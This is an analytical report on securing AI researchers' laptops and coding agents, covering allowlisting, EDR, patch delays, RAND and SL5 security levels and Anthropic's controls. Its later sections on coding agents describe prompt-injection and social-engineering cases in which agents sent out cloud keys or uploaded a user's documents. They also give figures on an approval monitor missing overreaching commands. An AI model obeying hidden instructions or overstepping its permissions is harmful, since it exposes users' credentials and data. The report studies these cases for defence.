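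In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of critical undisclosed flaws across every major operating system and produced working exploits on the first try more than 80% of the time. Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, wrote that the development of zero-day exploits had "gone exponential". He expected adversaries to have similar abilities within six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027.

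This changes the argument of his earlier talk. States preferred easier methods partly because finding a new flaw took scarce experts a long time. If an AI model can find one in hours, the attacker loses less when a victim discovers the flaw. AI can also make other parts of an attack easier. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malware against different security products and refine it until it escaped detection.

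The same technology could also make flaws scarcer. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Governments that buy hacking tools would then have fewer flaws to choose from. Apple, Microsoft, Google and other large companies are already using Mythos to harden their products under a programme called Project Glasswing.

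In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects defenders to gain in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach machines too slowly. People have searched most software only sparsely for flaws, so an attacker and a maker who look at the same program tend to find different ones. Once AI makes the search thorough, the maker can find and remove most of the flaws an attacker would find.

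The available figures fit the difficult period better than the long run. Microsoft fixed more than 400 flaws in August 2026 and, by Childs' count, about 1,400 in October. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker might have been saving, but only on machines that install it. Aspen Digital cites an average of less than one day between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. For flaws that attackers are known to exploit, the median time organisations take to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43.

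Together these numbers suggest that a typical organisation is exposed for about six weeks, although they come from different sets of flaws, and attackers never use most flaws. Google's zero-day counts end in 2025, before Mythos, so they can't show whether the supply of exploits has grown or shrunk since.

Research machines may benefit later than most because Project Glasswing covers the big platforms, while researchers also depend on GPU drivers and hundreds of small open-source packages. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will target open-source software most, because flaws are easier to find in public source code. A researcher who postpones a driver update until an experiment finishes now takes a larger risk than they would have in 2024.

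### Three layers and one shared failure

Security teams often justify several overlapping controls with a simple multiplication. Suppose a laptop has an allowlist, an EDR sensor and software that checks its local logs, and each misses 10% of attacks. These are assumed figures, not test results. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attack is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

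The 2026 Lazarus rootkit shows what is wrong with the assumption, since it interfered with all three kinds of protection through one kernel flaw. Let q be the share of attacks that use such a flaw and disable every layer. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks in total, but some of those misses now happen together. The chance that all three miss becomes

q + (0.1 − q)³ ÷ (1 − q)²

The first term covers attacks that disable everything. The second covers the remaining attacks, in which the layers fail independently.

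| Share of attacks that disable all three layers (q) | Chance that all three miss | Missed attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 |

If the products fail together on one attack in 100, the combined defence misses about 11 times as many attacks. A buyer who tested each product separately wouldn't notice, because each would still miss 10% in every row.

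Better products barely lower the combined miss rate. With q at 1%, cutting each layer's total misses from 10% to 5% reduces it only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Moving one layer off the laptop helps far more. If that layer instead checks logs on the training cluster, and misses 10% of attacks regardless of what happens to the laptop's kernel, the combined rate falls from 1.07% to about 0.18%.

The example assumes that a kernel exploit works from the start, but Lazarus had to run other code first, so the layers on the laptop had some chance to act before they failed. However, q is an average over all attackers. It may be close to 100% for a state team that already has a suitable flaw and has chosen one laboratory, and protection then depends almost entirely on the controls outside the laptop.

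## What do these controls cost researchers, and what lowers the cost?

Controls on the laptop still stop many ordinary intrusions, but they interfere with researchers' work every day. When an allowlist blocks a program they need, researchers have to wait for someone to approve it. Antivirus and EDR software can slow builds and data loading. Without administrator rights, a researcher can't install a driver when an experiment needs it. The security team also spends time on rules, requests and false alarms. Each of these problems has a different remedy, so a company that wants to reduce them should measure them separately.

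### Refusals and waiting

Small interruptions add up quickly. Suppose that a company has 500 researchers, that the allowlist refuses each of them two programs a week, and that each refusal takes ten minutes to sort out. The cost is

500 × 2 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours a week

That is the working time of about four full-time employees. The inputs are assumptions, and changing them makes a large difference.

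| Change to the example | Researchers' time lost each week |
|---|---|
| None | 167 hours |
| Rules written in advance prevent four refusals in five | 33 hours |
| Researchers can approve a program themselves in one minute | 17 hours |
| One refusal in ten stops work for four hours, and the rest take ten minutes | 550 hours |

The last row shows why an average can mislead. If most approvals take minutes but a few take half a day, the slow ones account for most of the lost time.

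The security team faces 1,000 requests a week in this example. If each takes an analyst five minutes, the work takes 83 hours, slightly more than two analysts can do in a 40-hour week. With two analysts, the backlog grows by 40 requests a week, and after ten weeks a new request waits about two working days. A third analyst would clear the backlog within a week.

Norman and Koehler simulated this kind of bottleneck in their imaginary agency. Two central teams approved software for up to 1,500 computers over about seven simulated years, while the users' tasks, and so the programs they needed, kept changing. Across 6,144 runs, allowlisting generally made the agency slower to adapt. The effect was smaller when the teams could process more requests or managed fewer computers. The results suggest that research groups, whose needs change faster than most, should plan for approval capacity before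 they enforce allowlisting, though a simulation can't show how many hours a real company would lose.

### Slower builds and data loading

Antivirus software often scans a file when a program creates or opens it, which makes the program wait. JetBrains' *Antivirus Impact on Build Speed*, a support page from a maker of code editors, warns that this can halt a build each time the compiler writes a new file. Installing a large Python package may be delayed in the same way, since it also writes thousands of small files.

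Microsoft has tried to reduce the delay with Dev Drive, a type of storage volume for developers, and a setting that lets its antivirus software scan a file after a program has opened it. Microsoft's *Dev Drive* reports that the two together improve build times by up to 30%, but doesn't say how much of that comes from the later scanning. The scanning change may account for only part of the gain. In another test, Microsoft (2023) kept scanning of the code folder turned off throughout, and moving a codebase of more than 500 projects to Dev Drive still made full builds 14% faster, or 28% faster with an added feature that avoids needless copying of files.

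EDR sensors also slow a machine because they record events. *Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured several widely used event collectors, the part of an EDR system that gathers these records. On computers with a single processor core, a collector slowed a web server by as much as 821%, so a one-second task would take more than nine seconds. Work that was mostly calculation slowed by under 3% on average. The web server slowed more because it constantly opens files and connections, each of which the collector records, while a long calculation produces few events.

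Published measurements of how much security software slows machine-learning work are hard to find. Training a small model on a workstation is mostly calculation, so a sensor probably slows it very little. Loading the training data could slow down much more. If a scanner adds one millisecond each time a program opens a file, a single process loading a million small images stored as separate files takes an extra 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, per pass through the data. Packing the images into 1,000 larger files would cut the number of scans a thousandfold, though each scan would take longer. The one-millisecond delay is an assumption, but a team can measure the actual delay by running the same loading job on a test machine with the security software on and then off.

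Buyers care a lot about such delays. Dong and colleagues interviewed ten managers at companies that make or use EDR products. All ten named the slowdown on users' machines as a limitation, while only two listed accuracy as a deciding factor in their choice. Most of the others thought they could fix accuracy later by improving the rules. In a follow-up survey with 37 usable responses, the most common answers were that a product should slow a machine by less than 3%, use less than 100 megabytes of its memory and raise fewer than 0.1 alarms per machine per day.

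At 0.1 alarms per machine per day, 500 research machines would produce 50 alarms a day, five times the number in the earlier worked example. Two of the managers wanted no more than 0.001 per machine, or one alarm every two days across all 500. A product tuned to that rate would save analysts a lot of time, but it would also have to ignore much of the unusual activity that research machines produce.

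### Administrator rights for an hour

There are also few public figures on how much losing administrator rights delays researchers. For example, a researcher who finds at nine in the evening that an experiment needs a new GPU driver would have to wait until someone from IT is back at work.

Researchers wait less if they can grant themselves temporary administrator rights. North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6* (2026) describes such a system for Macs, which was still in beta testing when it was released in July. A user types a reason and gets the rights immediately. Santa withdraws them when the time runs out or the user logs out, and it sends a record of each request to the management console.

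This takes the researcher about a minute. It doesn't help against a malicious package that is already running and waits for the researcher to ask. A security team can at least compare the record with what happened on the machine during that hour.

### How Google's employees vote on software

Google has one of the longest-running allowlists on software engineers' computers. *Fleet management at scale* (Mackness and Lucas, 2017) describes a fleet of nearly 250,000 computers on which employees could install common programs from a company catalogue. On Macs and Windows machines, anything else needed approval from colleagues. Santa enforced this rule on Macs, and the commercial product Carbon Black did so on Windows.

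When the allowlist blocked a program, a pop-up sent the employee to an internal website that displayed any warning signs about the program. If there was no obvious problem, the employee voted for the program and found one colleague to do the same, and both could then run it. Nobody could vote for software on the company's banned list. Once enough employees had installed a program, the security team reviewed it and added it to the catalogue, after which it needed no votes.

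After Google introduced Santa, requests to wipe and reinstall Macs because of malware fell by 78%. This is rare evidence of a benefit from allowlisting in a real company. Mackness and Lucas don't give the number of requests, the period or any other changes Google made at the time, so Santa may not account for the whole drop. People also request a reinstall only after someone notices the malware. The drop is therefore some evidence that Santa reduces common malware, but very little evidence that it stops a state operator's implant, which is designed to go unnoticed.

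Google later made the voting more elaborate. *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes a system called Upvote with two vote thresholds. When a program reaches the lower one, only the people who voted for it can run it. At the second, much higher threshold, everyone can. A mistaken vote therefore exposes a few machines rather than the whole fleet. If anyone flags the program as malware, voting stops until an administrator has reviewed it.

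Voters also get a report from VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus products. The report is useful against malware already in circulation, but new malware written for one company could easily get a clean report.

Other changes removed needless votes. Administrators could approve a trusted publisher's certificate, and employees could vote once for a whole Mac application instead of for each program inside it. New decisions had taken up to ten minutes to reach a Mac, so Google began sending them immediately.

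The exceptions matter most for an AI developer. Google let people who build and run new programs ask to leave Lockdown mode. If their machine passed certain checks, Santa moved it to Monitor mode, which blocks only software on the banned list. Google also adopted the compiler rule so engineers could run what they had just built. Suh and Saltonstall recommend keeping the opt-out for exceptional cases, but they don't say how many people used it.

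North Pole Security's *Social voting* gives a more flattering account, reporting that voting kept more than 100,000 Macs at Google in Lockdown mode for over a decade. Santa's creators founded the company, which sells a version of the same system and doesn't say how many of those Macs belonged to people who compiled code every day. Google stopped maintaining the public version of Upvote, but its *Note* on that decision says voting still works well inside Google.

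### A smaller roll-out, and the order of the stages

Praetorian is a security company whose engineers download and write hacking tools, so its machines hold even more unusual software than most research machines. Praetorian's *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote* describes how it introduced both programs. The company set up the servers, studied a small group of users closely, moved to the production system, trained its staff and then extended the allowlist to all users.

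During the user study, one person might have to approve 20 or 30 applications. As more people joined, the number fell below five, and many non-technical employees had none to approve. Praetorian doesn't explain the drop, but the first users' approvals probably covered much of what later users needed.

A pilot group can therefore save a lot of time. If all 500 researchers in the earlier example started on the same day and each had 25 refusals that took ten minutes apiece, the company would lose about 2,080 hours. If 50 of them started first and had 25 refusals each, and the other 450 then had five each, it would lose about 580 hours. Research groups with very different tools would save less because they can share fewer approvals.

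Praetorian still lost productive time in the first couple of days, which its managers had to accept. It also saw benefits it hadn't been sure of: staff discovered programs on their machines that they no longer used, and some began running one-off tools in disposable virtual machines. Praetorian gives no figures for refusals after the roll-out or for malware blocked. It also kept an EDR product, since Santa doesn't check scripts.

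A research group could take much the same route:

1. Run the allowlist in audit mode for several weeks, including at least one busy period before a deadline.
2. Write rules from the log, beginning with the programs that most people use, on machines the team has reason to think are clean.
3. Enforce the rules on a small pilot group that includes people who compile code every day.
4. Extend enforcement group by group, with a quick way to return a group to audit mode if its work stops.

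North Pole Security's console now helps with the second step by reporting which groups are nearly ready for enforcement and which rules would bring them closer. For the fourth step, the company's slides show a roll-out in stages of 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

North Pole Security suggests that customers start with the sales department, whose software is predictable, and watch for a week before enforcing the rules everywhere. This is a sensible way to learn how the system behaves, but an AI developer that postponed the difficult groups indefinitely would leave the laptops with keys to the cluster unprotected.

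### When people work around the controls

People who find a control too slow look for ways to avoid it, and software makers often help them. JetBrains' editors can check whether Windows is scanning the folders they write to and offer to exempt those folders. In its own build test, Microsoft described turning off scanning for the code folder as "a commonly deployed configuration".

Macs have a similar problem. According to the manual for nextest, a test runner for the Rust programming language, Apple's malware scanner can make even the simplest test take more than 0.2 seconds. For the best speed, the manual recommends exempting every program started from the terminal, where developers type commands. On a research machine, that may include nearly all the day's work, from package installations to coding agents.

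Each exemption is reasonable to a developer who wants a faster build, but together they turn off scanning in the places where freshly downloaded code arrives. Performance mode delays the scan instead of skipping it. Microsoft's *Protect Dev Drive using performance mode* explains that a delayed scan gives less protection than an immediate one, because the program can open the file first, but significantly more than exempting the folder. The mode works only on a trusted Dev Drive, with Microsoft's software as the main antivirus product.

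Researchers can also avoid the controls by working on personal computers. Praetorian worried that its staff would do this if the allowlist became too much trouble. Once a researcher copies a repository to a home computer, none of the four controls apply to it there. The company's login service can block that computer, but the code is already on it. A security team judging a roll-out should check whether work has moved to personal computers, because allowlist refusals also fall when people stop using the company's machines.

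The least visible workaround is to approve every request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. These users were mostly developers, who could understand the commands they were approving.

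Most of the requests behind the 93% approval rate probably concerned harmless commands, and approving those was correct. But someone who approved 93% of requests without reading them would stop only seven harmful commands in 100. An allowlist that lets researchers approve their own software also depends on them reading each request, although it interrupts them less often.

### Five ways to approve unfamiliar software

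| Design | What it costs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-approval with a stated reason | About a minute for each program | Protection when somebody has deceived the researcher |
| Approval by a colleague | Two people's time, and a wait at night or at weekends | A careful check, if colleagues approve out of politeness |
| Stricter rules for people with sensitive access | Longer waits for those people | Speed on some of the most important projects |
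| A locked laptop with a disposable virtual machine | Start-up time, file transfers and often the direct use of the GPU | The EDR sensor's record of what happens inside |
| Two separate machines | A second computer to buy, patch and carry | Convenience, and safety if people move files or logins between them |

Self-approval works like Santa's Standalone mode, so it has the same weakness against a fake job interview. The stated reason mainly helps investigators find out later why a program is on a machine.

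Requiring a colleague's approval can help against fake job interviews. A researcher secretly applying for another job would have to ask someone at work to vote for the other company's coding test. Many would run it elsewhere instead, which is what the employer should want. The vote helps only if the allowlist blocks part of the test.

Thresholds can differ between groups. North Pole Security gives the example of requiring 20 votes to make a program available to all administrators of live systems, but only three for developers. It also describes customers who let engineers approve their own software while sales and finance staff need a manager's permission. At an AI company, that second arrangement puts the stricter check on the wrong group, because an engineer's laptop can often start a training job and a salesperson's usually can't.

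Strict rules for a few people may take less of researchers' time than moderate rules for everyone. Suppose that 50 of the 500 researchers can export model weights or change the training code. If each of their two weekly refusals takes an hour, they lose 100 hours a week. The other 450, who approve their own programs in a minute, lose 15. Together they lose 115 hours, compared with 167 when every refusal takes ten minutes. Stricter rules for sensitive access also give the company a reason to keep that group small, and researchers a reason to give up access they no longer use.

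A researcher who wants to try some code once can run it in a disposable virtual machine. The laptop can keep a strict allowlist, and deleting the virtual machine normally deletes whatever the code left behind. As with a container, shared folders and copied keys weaken the separation between the code and the laptop. Experiments that need a powerful GPU usually have to run in a virtual machine on a server, where the company can also record what the experiments do.

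Two separate machines give stronger protection, because a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines can't give an attacker on one access to the other. A researcher might use a locked laptop for messages, code review and access to the cluster, and an open workstation for experiments. Many already have both computers, so the main difficulty is keeping the two kinds of work apart. If someone logs in to the company chat or the cluster from the workstation even once for convenience, the workstation holds credentials that were supposed to stay on the laptop. Code also needs a review before it moves from the workstation to the laptop.

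Some products try to reduce refusals without choosing any of these designs. North Pole Security's *northpolesec/santa 2025.12* introduced an option for developers to switch to Monitor mode for a set time, after which their Mac returns to Lockdown mode. This is safer than Google's open-ended exemption, but a credential thief needs only a few seconds in Monitor mode.

North Pole Security's *News from the North Pole* also lists rules, introduced in January 2026, that automatically update the allowlist for software from Homebrew, npm and other package managers. They save researchers and the security team a great deal of work. They could also approve a poisoned release, so they work best with a minimum age for new releases. The same page notes that Apple has built allow and deny lists into macOS 27, so a small company may not need a separate product. North Pole Security, which sells additional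 controls, argues that a managed fleet needs more than a list.

### Coding agents

A coding agent works under the researcher's account but much faster, so the controls can block it more often in an hour than they block a person in a week, and each block may stop its work until somebody responds. A researcher who leaves several agents running overnight has a strong motive to approve everything in advance.

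Permission requests from agents can easily take up more of researchers' time than an allowlist does. If 500 researchers each answer 100 requests a day, at ten seconds per request, the company loses about 694 hours in a five-day week, four times as much as in the first example. These figures are again assumptions, but many people who work with agents all day will recognise the problem.

Anthropic reduced the number of permission requests by running Claude Code in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The agent can read files, but it can change them only inside the project folder, and it has no network access unless the user grants it. Within those limits it works mostly without asking. Permission requests fell by 84%, which would reduce the 694 hours to about 111.

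Most controls on a research machine improve safety but take up people's time. The sandbox improves safety and saves time, because a fixed limit replaces hundreds of hurried decisions. How much it protects depends on where the researcher sets that limit. If an agent can read the whole disk, it can read the SSH keys, and only the lack of a network connection stops it from sending them elsewhere.

In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a staff member tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's cloud keys to an outside server. When the company repeated the test 25 times, the agent sent the keys 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on which folders the agent could read would have prevented the theft.

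Network limits hinder research because agents need to read documentation, fetch datasets and install packages, so the list of permitted addresses tends to grow. Each address also allows more than it seems to. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's service because it can't function otherwise. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request that didn't carry the user's own session token.

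Code repositories and cloud storage pose the same risk on a research machine because anyone can open an account there. An internal package mirror is much safer to permit if agents can download from it but not upload to it. The new version of Santa can also apply network rules to individual programs, such as letting a developer tool contact only the company's package registry. That feature was in beta too.

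Another way to reduce interruptions is to use a second model to select which commands need a person's approval. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of those that go further than the user wanted. An agent that ran 1,000 harmless commands would have about four blocked, which is a small burden. But if it overstepped ten times, one or two of those actions would probably go ahead. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

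Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the user's answer. A sandbox around the whole tool would have limited what that code could do, even before the user was asked.

A virtual machine separates the agent from the laptop more completely, but takes longer to start and can fail in new ways. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside one, so the product was useless whenever the virtual machine didn't start. The company then moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their EDR sensors couldn't record anything inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect its logs afterwards, but Anthropic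 admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Running an agent in a virtual machine is probably worth losing some of the EDR record if the agent runs unfamiliar code all day, provided that the virtual machine holds little worth stealing. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the laptop and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions, which the company can cancel without logging the user out. A research group could do the same for the training cluster, with a token that lets the agent start small jobs in one project but not read saved models. The agent could then install anything, and a poisoned package would reach only one folder and a small amount of computing time.

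## What do security standards and AI developers require of these machines?

How much of this burden an AI developer should accept depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. The most detailed public guide is the appendix to RAND's 2024 report, which lists measures for each security level (SL). RAND calls these lists benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to be at SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of them.

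### Employee devices in RAND's five levels

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the main additions for employees' devices:

| Level | Software | Deadline for security updates | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Antivirus; a check of a program's reputation before the organisation relies on it | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Recent hardware with a security chip such as a TPM; a screen lock after about a minute |
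| SL2 | Extended detection and response (XDR); monitoring software on any device that joins the internal network | Seven days | Disk encryption on all company devices; remote deactivation of lost ones |
| SL3 | An inventory of everything installed; a blocklist of problem software | Two days for critical updates | No network access for non-compliant devices; USB ports closed to unapproved hardware |
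| SL4 | "Strict application allowlisting" | As SL3 | A much simpler operating system, such as a Chromebook's; continuing checks for compromise |
| SL5 | Only software built in-house or by "an extremely reliable source" | As SL3 | Hardware only from highly trusted suppliers |

XDR combines records from endpoints with those from sources such as email, networks and cloud services.

The update deadlines are stricter than ordinary practice. An organisation that took the median 43 days to finish patching would miss even the SL1 deadline. RAND also applies the deadlines to all software, including firmware, so a research group that holds back new packages for a week would need to exempt critical fixes from that delay at SL3.

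Researchers would notice the biggest change between SL3 and SL4. At SL3 the organisation tracks what is on its devices and blocks known problems, so a researcher can still try a new tool. At SL4 nothing runs until somebody has reviewed it for significant vulnerabilities. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms "likely would not pass a strict review because of their many dependencies". An organisation would have to work very hard to secure them, or build its own.

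RAND allows an exception for "an important business need". PyTorch is critical to AI developers' work, so the exception could let it in even though it would fail the review. It is also unclear how many laptops the rule covers, because it applies to devices with access, and a company can reduce their number by giving most researchers an interface that runs a model without exposing its weights. RAND asks for such interfaces from SL3 upwards.

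Organisations may need a form of allowlisting one level earlier, at SL3, because RAND also asks them to implement NIST Special Publication 800-171, the US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The second revision of that standard let an organisation choose between blocking listed programs and allowing only listed ones. The third revision, from May 2024, requires organisations to allow only listed programs.

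RAND also calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the organisation believes it would hold after all the others had failed. An allowlist and an EDR sensor on the same laptop hardly count as two layers, since the 2026 Lazarus rootkit used one kernel flaw to interfere with several kinds of protection. Most of the eight layers at SL5 would have to be outside the laptop.

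The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 should contain. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity, as strict allowlisting can. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which contribute most to security. RAND therefore had to judge when allowlisting becomes worth the disruption, and placed it at SL4 without measurements to settle the question.

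### Devices that hold research know-how

RAND wrote those lists to protect weights, which should not be on a laptop from SL2 upwards. Research code and notes are usually kept on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up matching lists for this know-how, numbered ISL1 to ISL5. Each list adds to RAND's measures for weights at the same-numbered level.

The ISL scheme puts EDR at ISL1, on every laptop, desktop and server that stores algorithmic insights or administers a system that does. Two years earlier, RAND's example of endpoint security at the lowest level was antivirus software. ISL2 adds central device management and an allowlist for browser extensions, while strict restrictions on programs come two levels later. This order is sensible for research machines because few experiments depend on a browser extension, and the browser is often logged in to the company's other systems.

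Researchers would begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, which bans personal devices and, with rare exceptions, removable drives. It also restricts screenshots and copying data into unmanaged applications, and calls for a separate environment for cloning outside code repositories. That environment would also help against a fake coding test, if the researcher used it. The security team periodically closely inspects selected sensitive devices and may take some apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers.

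For ISL3, the study suggests turning off hibernation on machines that handle insights, so that the contents of memory never reach the disk. This conflicts with the usual advice for travel, because hibernation protects a stolen laptop better than sleep does. Shutting the laptop down completely before travel addresses both concerns.

At ISL4, the study allows only AI coding assistants that run locally, and it allows remote work only from approved, fixed locations. Both restrictions would be difficult for a company whose researchers travel often and leave cloud-hosted agents running all day.

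A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. At such a company, a laptop that holds unpublished research code but has no access to the weights would need EDR, disk encryption and weekly updates, but could still run any program its owner downloaded.

### Two environments in the SL5 Standard

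Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft SL5 Standard of March 2026. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It largely determines what a laptop could still do, though it is not a full list of laptop settings.

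The draft adds requirements to existing controls from NIST's main catalogue. The relevant control, CM-7(5), requires an organisation to block all software except what it has authorised. By itself, this control lets the organisation decide which software is covered, and NIST's notes list scripts, libraries and drivers as things it may choose to examine separately. A company could therefore comply by authorising Python as a single program, without restricting the scripts that Python runs.

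Thiergart and colleagues close that gap for the most sensitive systems, which they call Weight Enclaves. These are isolated and have direct access to the protected models. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding there, which rules out notebooks.

A wider network with no connection to the outside world surrounds the enclaves. Researchers can run code there that has not passed full human review, and so can AI models that write and run their own experiments. The experiments run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Software outside those machines should still follow the allow-by-exception principle, though the draft lets organisations balance this against the speed of development.

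Under these rules, a researcher testing a new training method writes the code at a terminal on the isolated network and tries it on a small model in a confined machine. Any new Python package the code needs first goes through automated screening in a separate staging area, and a person may review it if the screening flags something. To run the method on a protected model's weights, the researcher submits the code for testing and signing, then waits for the enclave to run it. Fixing a mistake found at that point requires another round of testing and signing.

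The draft allows people to reach the isolated network only from a Red Zone, a windowless, shielded area with guarded entrances and no wireless equipment. A researcher's ordinary laptop, used at home or in a café, belongs in a Black Zone, which has no network path to protected information. An implant on that laptop could still steal email or help an intruder learn who works on what, but it could not log in to the cluster. The laptop's security controls can therefore be fairly permissive.

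This is a much stricter form of the two-machine arrangement, with correspondingly larger drawbacks. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Read literally, the draft would require every researcher who uses the isolated network to have either an escort for the whole working day or that clearance, which it otherwise describes as one for custodians of the weights.

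The draft also leaves open how much research has to move inside. Its threat model includes research that could help a rival develop comparable models, but its building rules define protected information as the models and secrets. Which building rules apply depends on whether the organisation also wants to prevent theft of algorithms. If it doesn't, much valuable code might stay on ordinary laptops, which would still need the full set of controls.

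### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published one of the fuller accounts of endpoint controls at an AI developer. In October 2024 it released non-binding plans for its ASL-3 Security Standard, which it intended for more dangerous models. It planned to enforce "binary authorization on every endpoint" (a binary is a compiled program). Staff would need approval to install any software locally, and devices that missed critical updates would lose some access until they were updated.

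By May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had "implemented binary allowlisting mechanisms". It called allowlisting and EDR "a key part" of its security strategy and said industry experience had shown them to be particularly effective against unauthorised and malicious software, but it gave no figures. It did not repeat the words "every endpoint", or say whether the allowlist covered scripts and libraries or how engineers got approval for programs they had just compiled.

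It claimed only that the allowlist, together with EDR, blocks "less sophisticated malware". That limited claim fits the evidence from Binance and elsewhere, where attackers ran their code through tools that engineers use every day.

The ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, basic insiders and "undifferentiated" attacks by state-sponsored groups, such as a lure sent to thousands of people. It excluded nation-state attackers and advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups that pursue a chosen target for a long time. A fake recruiter who spends weeks targeting one Anthropic engineer would probably fall outside the standard.

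RAND reserves strict allowlisting for SL4, the level meant to stop standard state operations, while Anthropic adopted a form of it under a standard that excluded such operations. Neither is wrong, because an allowlist can approve everything from a thousand publishers or only 50 reviewed programs. A company's list of controls is therefore a poor guide to its security level.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop can do much of what that employee can, and RAND notes that measures against insiders also work against attackers who have taken over employees' devices. A company that does less about skilled insiders may therefore also be less protected against skilled intruders on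 laptops.

Anthropic had controls that limited what one laptop could reach. An employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It called those limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that an intruder would struggle to copy a model before somebody noticed.

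Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.0 (February 2026) added a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around the roadmap and reports and covers the ASL levels in an appendix. The 2025 account of the laptops was therefore written under an earlier policy.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company began a company-wide hardening effort in early April because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block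 all outbound traffic by default.

Most of these changes are on servers. Anthropic also expanded "host-level observability" so that it can see unexpected behaviour on its infrastructure as it happens. This resembles EDR, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it includes laptops or whether the allowlist has changed. It says it uses sandboxes or automatic checks for its most autonomous internal AI agents. The overall direction makes sense if the company assumes that intruders will compromise some laptops.

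### What other developers have said

OpenAI's most specific public statements about its employees' devices cover one incident, the worm of May 2026, and one control, the package-manager settings that two infected machines had not yet received. Google has described its allowlist for Macs in unusual detail, including the exemptions for people who build software, but that description is years old and covers its general workforce, not Google DeepMind's current researchers. Microsoft publishes extensive advice for customers on BitLocker, App Control and Intune, but this doesn't show which settings Microsoft applies to its own AI staff.

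Comparable first-hand accounts from Meta and xAI are hard to find, but that doesn't mean they lack these controls. Publishing a list of approved publishers or exempt machines would help attackers, and Anthropic says it deliberately omits sensitive details.

Contributors to the SL5 Standard include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Rob Joyce and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues state that a contributor doesn't necessarily endorse the whole document. Being listed as a contributor also doesn't commit anyone to building a Red Zone.

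### What audits and certificates show

Anthropic's statements can be set against RAND's lists, at least in outline.

| RAND's measure | Anthropic's public statement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Updates within seven days, or two for critical ones (SL2 and SL3) | A 2024 plan to update devices centrally and restrict those that fall behind | The deadline, and how many devices meet it |
| Network access only for compliant devices (SL3) | Device health monitoring and device authorisation, in 2025 | The settings and the number of exceptions |
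| Security staff of at least 5% of headcount (SL3) | 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles", in 2025 | How many belong to the security team itself |
| Testing by an elite outside team (SL3) | Simulated attacks by outside specialists | The results |
| Strict allowlisting (SL4) | Binary allowlisting, in 2025 | How strict it is, and how many machines enforce it |

Certificates add little to the last column. Anthropic holds several, of which SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 are the most relevant to laptops. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant compares a company's controls with general criteria. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. Under the criteria, a company should prevent or detect unauthorised and malicious software, but it can choose how. Antivirus software and a rule about who may install programs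 could be enough.

ISO 27001 certification covers how an organisation manages security. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and records its reasons, and an auditor checks that it follows its own process. Allowlisting is one of many controls it can choose. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which may not include the research group.

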